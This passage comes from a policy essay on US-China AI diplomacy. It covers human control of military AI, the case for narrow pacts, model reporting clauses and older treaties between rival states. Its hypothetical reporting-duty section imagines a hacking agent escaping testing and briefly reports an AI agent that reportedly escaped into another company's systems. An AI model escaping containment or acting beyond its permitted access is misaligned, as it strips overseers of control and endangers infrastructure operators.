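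Beijing doesn't seem to have published a matching account. The closest Chinese statement came two months earlier, during the White House visit that also produced the channel for AI-related incidents. Xi said the two countries should ensure the development of AI is "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He was talking about AI in general and didn't mention weapons. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

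The two leaders met in the same week as the Geneva conference, where Trump's diplomats were helping to remove binding language on autonomous weapons. The two positions are consistent if the Shenzhen understanding calls only for some human involvement in major operations, because both armies probably work that way already. In that case, the Pentagon would not have to close the Autonomous Warfare Command it set up in October.

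### Whose interests does human control protect?

Some people want human control for the sake of the victims. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. On this view, having a machine sort people into those who live and those who die is an insult to human dignity, even if the sorting is accurate. The ICRC (2026) therefore recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

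Governments developing autonomous weapons answer that these weapons can save soldiers' lives, keep working when an enemy jams communications and perhaps hit targets more accurately, according to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a paper from the Finnish research institute FIIA. If greater accuracy meant fewer dead civilians, many people living near a target would prefer the machine. Artillery crews also kill people they never see, and few would call that respectful. The dignity argument is strongest where a soldier can see the victim and might hold fire, but the officer with 20 seconds can rarely see the victim.

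Others want human control so that someone is legally responsible, since a court can't punish a drone. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a campaign coalition's statement to the UN experts, says that responsibility cannot pass to machines and that accountability is possible only with meaningful control. Both claims matter because an army could easily name a responsible person without giving that person any real choice. If the man with the crutch dies, the officer's name is on the approval, while the people who set the 20-second limit are harder to find. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the officer's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

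Governments also want human control because they want weapons to obey orders. Every army wants this, and so should everyone else, since a weapon that ignores its commanders could start a war. But this kind of control protects whoever gives the orders, and obedient weapons follow the laws of war only if their orders are lawful. In China, the armed forces answer to the Communist Party, whose leader can insist on human control of every weapon without accepting any limit on his own power. Obedient weapons would even increase his power, because they would carry out orders that people sometimes refuse. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and a military court sent him to prison.

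Elected leaders can give terrible orders too, which is one reason democracies require soldiers to refuse orders that are plainly illegal. A UN agreement on autonomous weapons would not necessarily help people whose own government turns such weapons on them, because the CCW applies to armed conflict, including civil war, but not to riots and similar disturbances. The treaty probably would not cover police using armed robots against the warehouse workers' banned march.

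### Are the words worth having?

Løvold reports that after the Geneva conference, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, complained of an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Vague agreements can also do harm. Governments can point to them when campaigners ask for real limits, and each side may believe that the other has promised more than it has. If a Chinese drone swarm sank a ship, the United States might accuse China of breaking its word, and China could reply that a human was in control because a colonel had started the swarm.

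The nuclear promise is still worth having. Its main term needs little interpretation, because a decision to use nuclear weapons is easy to recognise and very few people have the authority to make it. The leaders who made the promise are also more likely to keep it because neither an American nor a Chinese president wants to surrender that decision to software, though their reason may have more to do with power than with the dignity of victims.

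The Shenzhen understanding is much less useful so far. It would be most useful inside the two armed forces, where an officer who thought a new system was being rushed could cite the president's own commitment against it. An American officer can try this with Bessent's words, but a Chinese officer can hardly quote an American treasury secretary, so a published Chinese text would be an improvement even if it were just as vague.

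More precise terms would be better still, but they may attract less support. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a series of summits on military AI. China endorsed the general declaration at the first summit in 2023, but not the more detailed plan that more than 60 countries, including the United States, backed in 2024. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a text on putting the earlier ideas into practice, and neither the United States nor China signed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and could begin by agreeing which military operations count as major.

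## Can a narrow pact avoid taking sides on values?

A narrow pact is an agreement between states that covers a few specified dangers and includes no shared statement of values. Its supporters hope that one could make a disaster less likely even while the United States and China disagree about censorship, elections and the Communist Party. Negotiators can write a pact that each government has its own good reasons to accept. But they can't write one that helps everyone equally, and people who fear their own government will usually gain the least from it.

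### What the risk lists share

Such a pact needs some dangers that both governments already recognise. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) was an early attempt to find them, using eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, along with 16 company policies. It identified 314 specific risks and grouped them into 45 broader categories. The paper reports seven categories common to all three governments but lists ten, including discrimination, breaches of privacy, automated decisions and advice in heavily regulated fields. None of the ten mentions weapons or cyberattacks. On this evidence, the risks that all three governments recognised in 2024 seem to have been mostly matters of consumer protection.

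Only China's rules listed "disrupting social order," and only the United States' listed "disempowering workers," a category from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI that covered harms such as undue surveillance of staff. A pact limited to the categories both countries share would drop these two. Beijing might use the first to object to the warehouse worker's leaflet, and Washington might once have used the second to object to the warehouse's treatment of its staff.

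Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked more directly for subjects the two countries could discuss. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly government policies and company papers. They read them in the original languages, so a translator's choice between "safety" and "security" did not affect the results. They marked 430 passages and judged whether the two countries' views on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly. Two researchers made each judgement separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed, but the team did not measure how often they had differed.

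They found strong overlap on only two risks: AI systems that don't work reliably, and users who don't know enough about the systems they use. Overlap on privacy was weak. They rated overlap on "dangerous capabilities" as moderate, but this category covers very different dangers.

| Danger | American documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | A frequent concern | Fewer mentions |
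| Cyberattacks | AI that hacks on its own, and better tools for rival countries | AI that writes malware |
| Loss of control | Much discussion | Some concern about AI that copies itself or evades human control |
| Mass persuasion | A concern of AI companies, though not of Biden's order | Little direct discussion, but long-standing rules for services that can mobilise the public |

Even where both countries list a danger, they may classify it differently. When CAICT, the Chinese state think tank, tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals, it classified this as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order was concerned with how much easier AI would make it to build a weapon than the internet already does. A model that repeats a recipe from an old textbook might fail the Chinese test but cause little concern under the American approach.

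The American half of the comparison relies heavily on Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but newer documents suggest the overlap has survived. Xiao (2026), a Tsinghua University scholar, points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump issued an order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026, and that Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of a July speech to AI safety. The American documents cover cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and malicious use. Together with TC260's governance framework and the *Qiushi* essay, they show that both countries clearly recognise three frontier risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks and loss of control.

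Even if both countries recognize these risks, they may not give them equal priority. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts from a participant's point of view. The Americans mainly wanted to discuss catastrophes and loss of control. The Chinese participants were more interested in American limits on chip sales, model registration, content rules and copyright.

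### Agreement without shared values

A modus vivendi is an arrangement that parties with opposed values keep because it suits each of them. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, explained the term with a treaty between two rival states. Each state keeps the treaty because everyone can see that breaking it would be against its interests, partly because doing so would damage its reputation. If circumstances changed, either state would willingly pursue its aims at the other's expense.

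Rawls, an American philosopher, thought this was too fragile a basis for a democracy. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should suppress false religion, so each would tolerate the other only until it became dominant itself. Rawls hoped instead for an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens with different beliefs support the same constitution on moral grounds and would keep supporting it if their own group took power.

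His worry also applies to AI. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers believe that the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is large. If they are right, a pact might last only as long as the two countries stayed close in technology. But even a country far ahead in AI would lose people in a pandemic that began abroad, so it would still want foreign companies to refuse requests for pathogen designs. A pact on pathogens should therefore survive a shift in power better than a pact limiting military AI, which the stronger side might soon regret.

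The British philosopher John Gray thinks better of such arrangements. *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* (Ferrara, 2018) explains that Gray does not expect people ever to converge on one set of values, and that he judges a regime by how well it mediates between their different values. On this view, a pact between a democracy and an authoritarian state need not be a poor substitute for real agreement. Peaceful coexistence is worth pursuing because it serves interests that nearly all ways of life have.

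Ferrara objects that Gray also wants to rule out some bargains, and appeals to "universal human values" to do it, which brings back the moral principles he had hoped to do without. A narrow pact faces the same difficulty. Two governments could agree to exchange the names of each other's exiled critics. Both might benefit, and the arrangement might last for decades, but anyone who thinks it wrong has to appeal to some value other than the governments' interests.

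The parties may also disagree about what coexistence requires. Hausheer observes in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's book, that what one group considers peaceful coexistence can be undue interference to another. For example, an American website that publishes books banned in China is interfering by Beijing's standards but not by American ones.

Gray and Rawls discuss why opponents might keep an agreement, while the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains how they can find something to agree on. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. People can support the same law protecting an endangered species because they value nature, because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, or because it might provide a medicine. Similarly, a Chinese official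 may want chatbots to refuse requests for nerve agents because an attack would threaten social stability, while an American official may want to prevent deaths. They can adopt the rule without choosing between these reasons.

Sunstein also describes the reverse case, in which people agree on a principle but not on what it requires. For example, they may all believe in racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. "Chatbots must be safe" is an agreement of this kind, and it postpones the argument until someone has to decide about a particular chatbot.

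Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, but to reconcile researchers who study present harms with those who study long-term dangers, rather than rival governments. They warn that such an agreement can break down unexpectedly because nobody has explored where the underlying disagreement begins. A ban on help with chemical weapons might work for years until one country's police asked a model to design a stronger tear gas. They also warn that a quick practical deal can end a conversation that might have led to a better deal.

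### Four ways to write around a disagreement

Negotiators can avoid the word "safety" by naming a physical effect or a capability, much as ISO/IEC prefer "slip resistant" to "safe" for a floor. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes this pattern, in which people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular.

Some Chinese scholars favour this approach, though the two cited here do not speak for the Chinese government. In May 2026, Xiao called for work on "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In her September article, she suggests agreeing on categories of infrastructure to protect and on voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) of Fudan University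 proposes cooperation with clear boundaries on topics including cyberattacks, fraud, autonomous systems that escape control and the use of AI in nuclear command. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

Such a list can still lead to political disputes if the two countries define its terms differently. Both count power, water and banking as critical infrastructure. But China also includes public communications and information services, which could cover the systems it uses to filter the internet. The United States has included election systems since 2017. The negotiators would do better to write "power stations, water supplies and banks" than "critical infrastructure".

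The Chinese proposals aren't always narrow either. Cai lists the spread of false information among the shared threats, and Xiao suggests coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation. Governments that would disagree about whether the reporter's total of 412 dead soldiers is disinformation can't easily coordinate a response to it.

Even if a pact names the capability it restricts, governments can still disagree about who should test for it. Cai would welcome exchanges on testing methods, but says China can't accept one country's results as an international standard or allow safety tests to become a pretext for intrusive audits of training data and models. Both governments could therefore agree to control "models able to design a pathogen" without ever agreeing that a particular model meets that description.

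Another method is to let each state define the terms for itself. This works reasonably well for duties that a government carries out at home. If each government promises to stop its own companies from releasing models that it considers too dangerous, Beijing's definition doesn't bind anyone in California. The method fails when one state has to act on the other's definition. If the United States promised to help investigate "AI-enabled crime" and China defined the crimes, American police could have to look for the author of a pamphlet against one-party rule.

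Negotiators can also leave a term vague on purpose. In Sunstein's examples from American law, legislators who could not agree on details told regulators to require what was "feasible" or to leave "a margin of safety". This can work inside a country because an agency later sets a numerical limit and a court can review it. The United States and China have no agency or court that both would obey, so each would set its own limit.

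Vague wording can at least get talks started. Stix and Maas think the worst result is a principle so broad that it guides no action but still discourages people from discussing their differences. Negotiators can reduce this risk by assigning someone to make the wording more precise. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun suggests extending the promise of human control over nuclear weapons to other strategic systems and having unofficial experts begin by discussing which systems to include.

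Finally, the two governments could do without a joint text. In July 2026, Sheehan called this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would reduce the dangers from its own AI because doing so served its own security, whatever the other did. They would still meet to share warnings and testing methods, and to learn how seriously the other side took a danger. Sheehan doesn't expect the Americans to take Chinese assurances on trust, but he thinks experts can often tell in conversation whether the other side has done the work. If Chinese officials offered more safety only in exchange for American chips, he thinks the United States should refuse.

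MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, support this approach and would not even aim for shared norms. They would start with a few technical problems: cyberattacks, weapons, and errors that could damage infrastructure. Their model is the two countries' 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. They say each government had already decided on that policy for its own reasons, and the two negotiated when and where to announce it.

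Working in parallel avoids the need for a common definition of safety, but it also makes failure harder to notice. Beijing could add 500 questions on core socialist values to its chatbot tests, Washington could add 500 on pathogens, and both could truthfully report that they had strengthened safety testing. The approach also doesn't help much when a precaution could put a country at a disadvantage. If American officials delayed a powerful model for several months of testing, they would worry about Chinese companies catching up. Geopolitechs expects this worry to make Washington press China for similar controls, and the two governments would then be bargaining again. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

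### One reporting duty in two versions

Suppose the negotiators want each country to warn the other when something goes wrong. A broad clause would require them to report "serious AI safety incidents". A narrow clause would require them to report "loss of control over a model able to attack infrastructure". Three invented events show the difference:

- A company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes and breaks into an electricity company's computers. Its makers can't stop it for six hours.
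- Activists use a chatbot to write 50,000 posts urging people to gather outside a ministry.
- A student asks a model to write a program that gets past internet censorship, and a million people install it.

| Event | Broad clause | Narrow clause |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway hacking agent | Both governments would probably call it an incident | Both would have to report it |
| Protest posts | An incident to Beijing, but probably not to Washington | No report, because the activists controlled the chatbot |
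| Censorship tool | An incident to Beijing, and perhaps a success to Washington | No report, because the model did what the student asked |

The runaway agent is a realistic scenario. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source Chinese model helped contain it. A prompt report would let the other country check its own networks and might stop it from mistaking an accident for an attack. Xiao considers such mistakes an underappreciated danger, because governments may struggle to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a hostile one.

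The broad clause could cause trouble over the other two events. If the activists had used an American chatbot, Beijing might accuse Washington of concealing an incident and ask who had written the posts. Washington would then have to either help the Chinese police or appear to break the agreement.

Even the narrow clause could occasionally cover political speech. If an agent able to attack infrastructure escaped and began writing protest posts, its country would have to report it. But the duty would arise because nobody could stop the agent, and would be the same whatever the agent wrote.

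Without the words "loss of control", Beijing could argue that its internet filters are infrastructure and that any model able to write the student's program can attack them. As a second safeguard, the drafters could define an attack as damaging a system or shutting it down, which would exclude getting around it.

The narrow clause is easier to agree on because it covers much less. It does not cover a criminal who shuts down a hospital with a model that obeys every command, or a medical system that gives thousands of patients the wrong dose without anyone noticing. The negotiators would need separate clauses for these cases. They would also have to decide whether losing control for six seconds counts, and which test shows that a model is "able to" attack a power station. Usually only the country where an accident happened would know about it, and its army would be especially reluctant to report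 a military system that had escaped.

### Neutral reasons and unequal results

Philosophers distinguish two ways in which a state's rules can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. A rule is neutral in its justification if the reasons for it don't assume that one way of life is better than another. It is neutral in its effect if it leaves every way of life equally well off. A law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets is meant to prevent head injuries, so its justification is neutral between religions. Its effect isn't, because a Sikh who wears a turban can't easily obey it. Britain therefore exempted turbaned Sikhs from its helmet law in 1976.

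The narrow reporting clause has a neutral justification, because a government can want to hear about a runaway hacking agent whatever it thinks of elections or one-party rule. The broad clause lacks one, since nobody can apply it without deciding whether a protest is a harm. Neither clause is neutral in effect, because a country with more of its industry online has more to gain from a warning, and a country with more frontier companies has more accidents to report.

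Almost no law or treaty has neutral effects, so it makes little sense to reject a narrow pact for lacking them. But unequal effects still matter, especially if the pact would leave some people worse off than they would be without one.

### Would the pact favour one side anyway?

Choosing which topics to cover seems to rank some harms above others. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep American export controls out of the talks, although limits on chips were among the Chinese experts' main concerns in the unofficial meetings. A pact limited to the risks that governments' lists share would also leave out undue surveillance of workers, which only one government listed.

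The best reply is that an agenda can reflect what two governments are able to do together without implying that other problems matter less, just as two towns can share a fire engine without deciding that fires matter more than schools. This reply is much less convincing if the governments call the result "the AI safety agreement", since people may conclude that whatever it omits isn't a safety problem. The governments could avoid this by naming the agreement after its contents, such as "the agreement on reporting runaway AI systems".

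A pact in which governments promise to act only against non-state actors favours governments, because it leaves out what they do themselves. It can treat Washington and Beijing equally and still favour Beijing over a dissident under surveillance. Its defenders can answer that it gives neither government any new right to spy on people, and that dissidents can also die in a pandemic. This is a good answer for rules about pathogens and runaway AI agents, but it fails if the pact also helps governments find their critics. The negotiators should therefore keep suspects' names and users' account details out of any exchange. They could also word the duties to cover "any" loss of control, including in a government laboratory, even if they doubted that an army would comply.

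If an American president signed an AI agreement with China that didn't mention censorship, Chinese officials could present the silence as approval of their system. The standard diplomatic remedy is a sentence saying that the agreement doesn't affect either side's position on anything else. Both governments could also keep criticising each other elsewhere. If they took parallel steps without signing an agreement, there would be no joint text to misrepresent.

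Officials may still feel pressure to keep quiet about human rights. To help the talks succeed, Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions just before a meeting and toning down talk that treats every AI development as part of a strategic rivalry. She isn't asking anyone to ignore human rights. But an official who wanted the next meeting to go well might also postpone a speech about Xinjiang, and no clause in the agreement could prevent that.

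The most technical objection is that methods for controlling models can also serve censorship. A company that learns how to stop its model from explaining nerve agents may be able to use the same method to stop it from discussing Tiananmen. Sheehan proposes a test for deciding what to share. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. This is a sensible start, but a better way to make models refuse requests could easily pass the test and still be very useful to a censor. The test should also account for how much a technique would help someone suppress lawful speech.

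Sharing safety research would often add little to Chinese censorship, because Chinese companies already know how to make models avoid political subjects. Research on controlling models can also help people undo censorship, as the edited versions of DeepSeek-R1 showed. New techniques are a greater concern than published ones, so the two countries might begin with methods that have little to do with speech, such as testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. MacCarthy and Schonander also suggest discussing ways to keep models inside secure environments. These would be safer to share than methods for training models to refuse requests, because they limit which computers a model can reach without limiting what it can tell its users.

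## What do existing agreements between rival states show?

Governments that distrust each other have been signing narrow agreements for decades, and some have worked much better than others. Three questions help explain why: which word in the text creates the duty, who decides what that word means, and what governments then did with it. The answers differ greatly across four older agreements. The American and Chinese talks on AI, which began in 2024, have produced only a few sentences of agreed text, but those sentences already have some of the same gaps.

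### Ships that must not aim at each other

In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and then crashed, killing its crew. Neither government wanted incidents like these to start a war, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

The agreement bars warships from aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships of the other navy, shining searchlights at their bridges or getting in the way of their formations. It also bars military aircraft from practising attacks on the other side's ships. A captain can see whether a gun is pointing at him, and his crew can photograph it. The two governments didn't have to agree on what an American fleet was doing in the Mediterranean, or on which of them was the aggressor in the Cold War.

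The negotiators left out one important rule, a fixed minimum distance between ships. The Soviet side wanted one and the Americans refused, so the text only requires a ship that is shadowing another to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. The navies could still argue over what distance was safe, but they sent complaints through their naval attachés and met every year to go over them. Serious incidents became rarer, and the meetings survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

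The agreement covers only the high seas and does not settle claims to territorial waters. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea. The Americans claimed a right to pass, while the Soviet Union said they had entered its territorial waters without permission. The agreement also leaves out drones, because it defines aircraft as military craft with people aboard.

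Clear rules don't guarantee good behaviour either. The United States and China adopted similar, non-binding rules for ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. China objects to American surveillance flights near its coast regardless of how the pilots behave. The rules at least let both sides argue about how close a plane came, which is a question of fact.

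### Interpol's ban on politics

Interpol passes police requests between 196 countries, many of them hostile to each other. Article 3 of its constitution forbids it to undertake activities of a political, military, religious or racial character. The ban matters most for red notices, which are requests to police worldwide to find a wanted person and hold them for extradition.

A government that asked Interpol for a red notice against a critic for "insulting the president" would probably fail. It would have a better chance if it accused the same critic of fraud, because Interpol relies heavily on the information the requesting government sends. Even an honest official may find it hard to say whether a case is political, because a politician can be both a dissident and a thief. Interpol therefore weighs the political side of a case against the ordinary crime.

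In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer living in Australia as a refugee, on a red notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol, whose rules protect refugees from the countries they fled, cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months. In 2021 Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, on a Chinese notice accusing him of terrorism. Interpol cancelled the notice the following month, but Morocco kept him in prison until 2025.

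These cases show how much damage a government can do before anyone checks its claims. They also show Interpol overruling its members, which very few international bodies can do. "Political" is a vague word, but at least the government making the request doesn't have the final say about what it means. Interpol rejected repeated Russian requests for help against the financier Bill Browder, a prominent critic of the Kremlin, and a separate commission hears complaints from people on its lists.

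### Terrorism, separatism and extremism

China, Russia and four Central Asian states signed the Shanghai Convention on terrorism, separatism and extremism in June 2001, on the day they founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. They promised to share information about the three offences and to treat them as grounds for extradition.

The convention's definitions of all three offences require violence, so a peaceful campaign for independence isn't separatism under this text. But under the same article, the definitions don't affect national laws that use the terms more broadly, and China has such a law. In 2014 a Chinese court sentenced the economist Ilham Tohti to life in prison for separatism. He had taught at a university and run a website about relations between Uyghurs and Han Chinese, and the court did not find that he had used violence.

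A government that receives a request can therefore apply either the treaty's narrow definition or its neighbour's broad law, and a friendly government has little reason to insist on the narrow one. In 2006 Uzbekistan arrested Huseyin Celil, a Uyghur activist with Canadian citizenship who was visiting his wife's family, and sent him to China, where a court gave him a life sentence for separatism and terrorism. His case shows how severely cooperation against "separatism" can affect a person, but it doesn't prove that the convention's wording made the difference, because Uzbekistan might have handed him over without it.

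The signatories faced real violence. Tajikistan had just come out of a civil war, and armed Islamists had raided Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan in the two previous summers. A treaty limited to bombings and armed raids would have covered those threats, but in 2017 the members adopted a new convention on extremism that also covers nonviolent "unconstitutional" actions, so who counts as an extremist depends partly on each member's constitution.

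### Any crime worth four years in prison

About 70 states, including China, Russia and many European countries, signed the UN cybercrime convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, so there is little evidence yet of how states will apply it.

Russia had proposed the treaty, and democracies spent years resisting Russia's attempts to include offences such as extremism. They largely succeeded, and the list of crimes that every member must outlaw is fairly narrow. It includes hacking, online fraud and sexual images of children.

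The treaty's breadth comes from a separate provision, which requires members to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A parliament can therefore bring an offence under this provision by raising its maximum sentence. Russia's offence of spreading false information about its army now qualifies because parliament raised the basic maximum from three years to five. If the reporter who counted 412 dead soldiers had stored notes with a company in another country, Russian police could ask that country for them as evidence of a serious crime.

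Setting a number of years makes sense because evidence of a murder or a kidnapping may be on a phone, and no list of crimes would be complete. An earlier UN treaty against organised crime uses the same threshold. As a safeguard, a government may refuse to help if the act isn't a crime under its own law, or if it has good grounds to think the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. The convention also says that nothing in it permits the suppression of free expression. Iran tried to delete that passage during the negotiations and lost the vote by 102 to 23.

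Germany could use these safeguards to refuse the Russian request. They would give much less protection to a reporter whose notes were in Belarus, because a government that also punishes criticism of the army has no reason to refuse. Since the requesting state defines what counts as a serious crime, the reporter's protection depends on whether the receiving state is willing to refuse.

### Geneva and Beijing

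The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two delegations had different aims. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which mainly wanted to discuss risks and misuse. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team, with support from the technical agencies, and Beijing seemed to treat AI as another way to stabilize relations with the United States.

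The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about limits on chip exports. China wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI, while the United States spoke more loosely of a "global consensus". The two sides published separate accounts and no joint statement. Neither had accepted a duty, so they didn't need to define any terms. The two presidents made their promise about nuclear weapons six months later.

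AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump told Fox News that they had discussed guardrails, but that these were hard to set up "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

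He probably meant terrorists and criminals, but taken literally, "non-state actors" covers nearly everyone who uses AI, including the companies that make the models. The promise would be especially odd for China, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download. To make the protocol work, the negotiators would have to specify which non-state actors and which models they meant, and specifying the actors would raise the dispute over who counts as a terrorist again.

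They also adopted a much broader phrase in Beijing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from that visit says the two presidents agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". CFR, an American think tank, noted that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave "strategic stability" a wider political meaning than the Americans did, including keeping competition within "proper limits".

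### One agreement, two official texts

According to Chinese state radio, the first exchange on AI under the new arrangement took place as part of the two countries' trade consultations, just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. During the visit, the leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. Each government then published its own account. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one in English.

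| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Included | Not mentioned |

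The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Beijing didn't contradict the announcement, but the Chinese list doesn't record any such agreement. The version that China Central Television published in Chinese uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, throughout.

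The difference probably has no practical effect at present. The White House seems to treat the terms as interchangeable. A menu heading on the page for The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from September reads "Lead the World in AI", and the same heading on the page for The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) from November reads "Lead the World in SI". Both pages still link to AI.gov. But many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A future American official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could point out that the system involved was far less capable than that, while the Chinese text would still cover it.

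In May the relationship was to rest on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had added "respect", a less obvious but more important change. Wang said in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) that respect includes respecting each country's choice of social system and development path, as well as its "core interests and major concerns".

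If Wang's reading is right, the United States has agreed to something about values after all. American officials needn't accept that reading, since "respect" could mean only courtesy between governments. Still, a Chinese diplomat could now cite the word if an American official used the AI talks to complain about censorship. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described the AI dialogue as part of building a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet.

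Wang also said that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The Chinese government's own list of eight outcomes doesn't include this promise, and the American passage on the dialogue contains nothing similar. He may have been summarising the conversation. If his wording appeared in a joint text, the two governments would need to decide whether "abuse" included rumours, unregistered chatbots and the other targets of the Chinese internet regulator's campaigns.

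### What counts as an incident?

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the American fact sheet doesn't define an incident. The Chinese list doesn't either. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

Bessent's team came closest to a definition in the talks before the summit, when it proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. This would exclude minor failures, such as a chatbot giving someone bad tax advice. But "national security" leaves the same things undefined as "safety" does. In China the term includes political security, and Americans can stretch its meaning too, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

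If the activists with 50,000 protest posts had used an American chatbot, the two governments would probably disagree about whether national security was at stake. The outcome would depend less on the definition than on who had to act.

Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. If each country warns the other only about its own models and decides for itself what counts as an incident, Washington would not count the protest posts and would send no warning. Beijing might use the channel to complain and ask who wrote the posts, but neither published text obliges the Americans to answer, so the disagreement would lead only to an awkward conversation.

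That would change if a later agreement required governments to investigate incidents or help each other respond. The United States would then be in much the same position as a country that receives a request under the UN cybercrime convention.

A channel that only permits messages can work without defined terms. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 agreement that set up this teleprinter line described it as for use "in time of emergency" but didn't define an emergency. American and Soviet leaders still used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, when each side wanted the other to understand what its ships were doing.

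Such a channel is weak because nobody has to use it. In February 2023, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes separate plans for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. It is unclear which line a government would use if a military AI system failed.

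### Chips, the UN and "minimum guardrails"

The two governments made this progress partly by leaving out the subjects that divide them most. Chip controls, which China had raised in Geneva, aren't among the eight outcomes on the Chinese list. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that AI chips and export controls were still unresolved in November. George Chen, a consultant she interviewed, thought both sides might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust.

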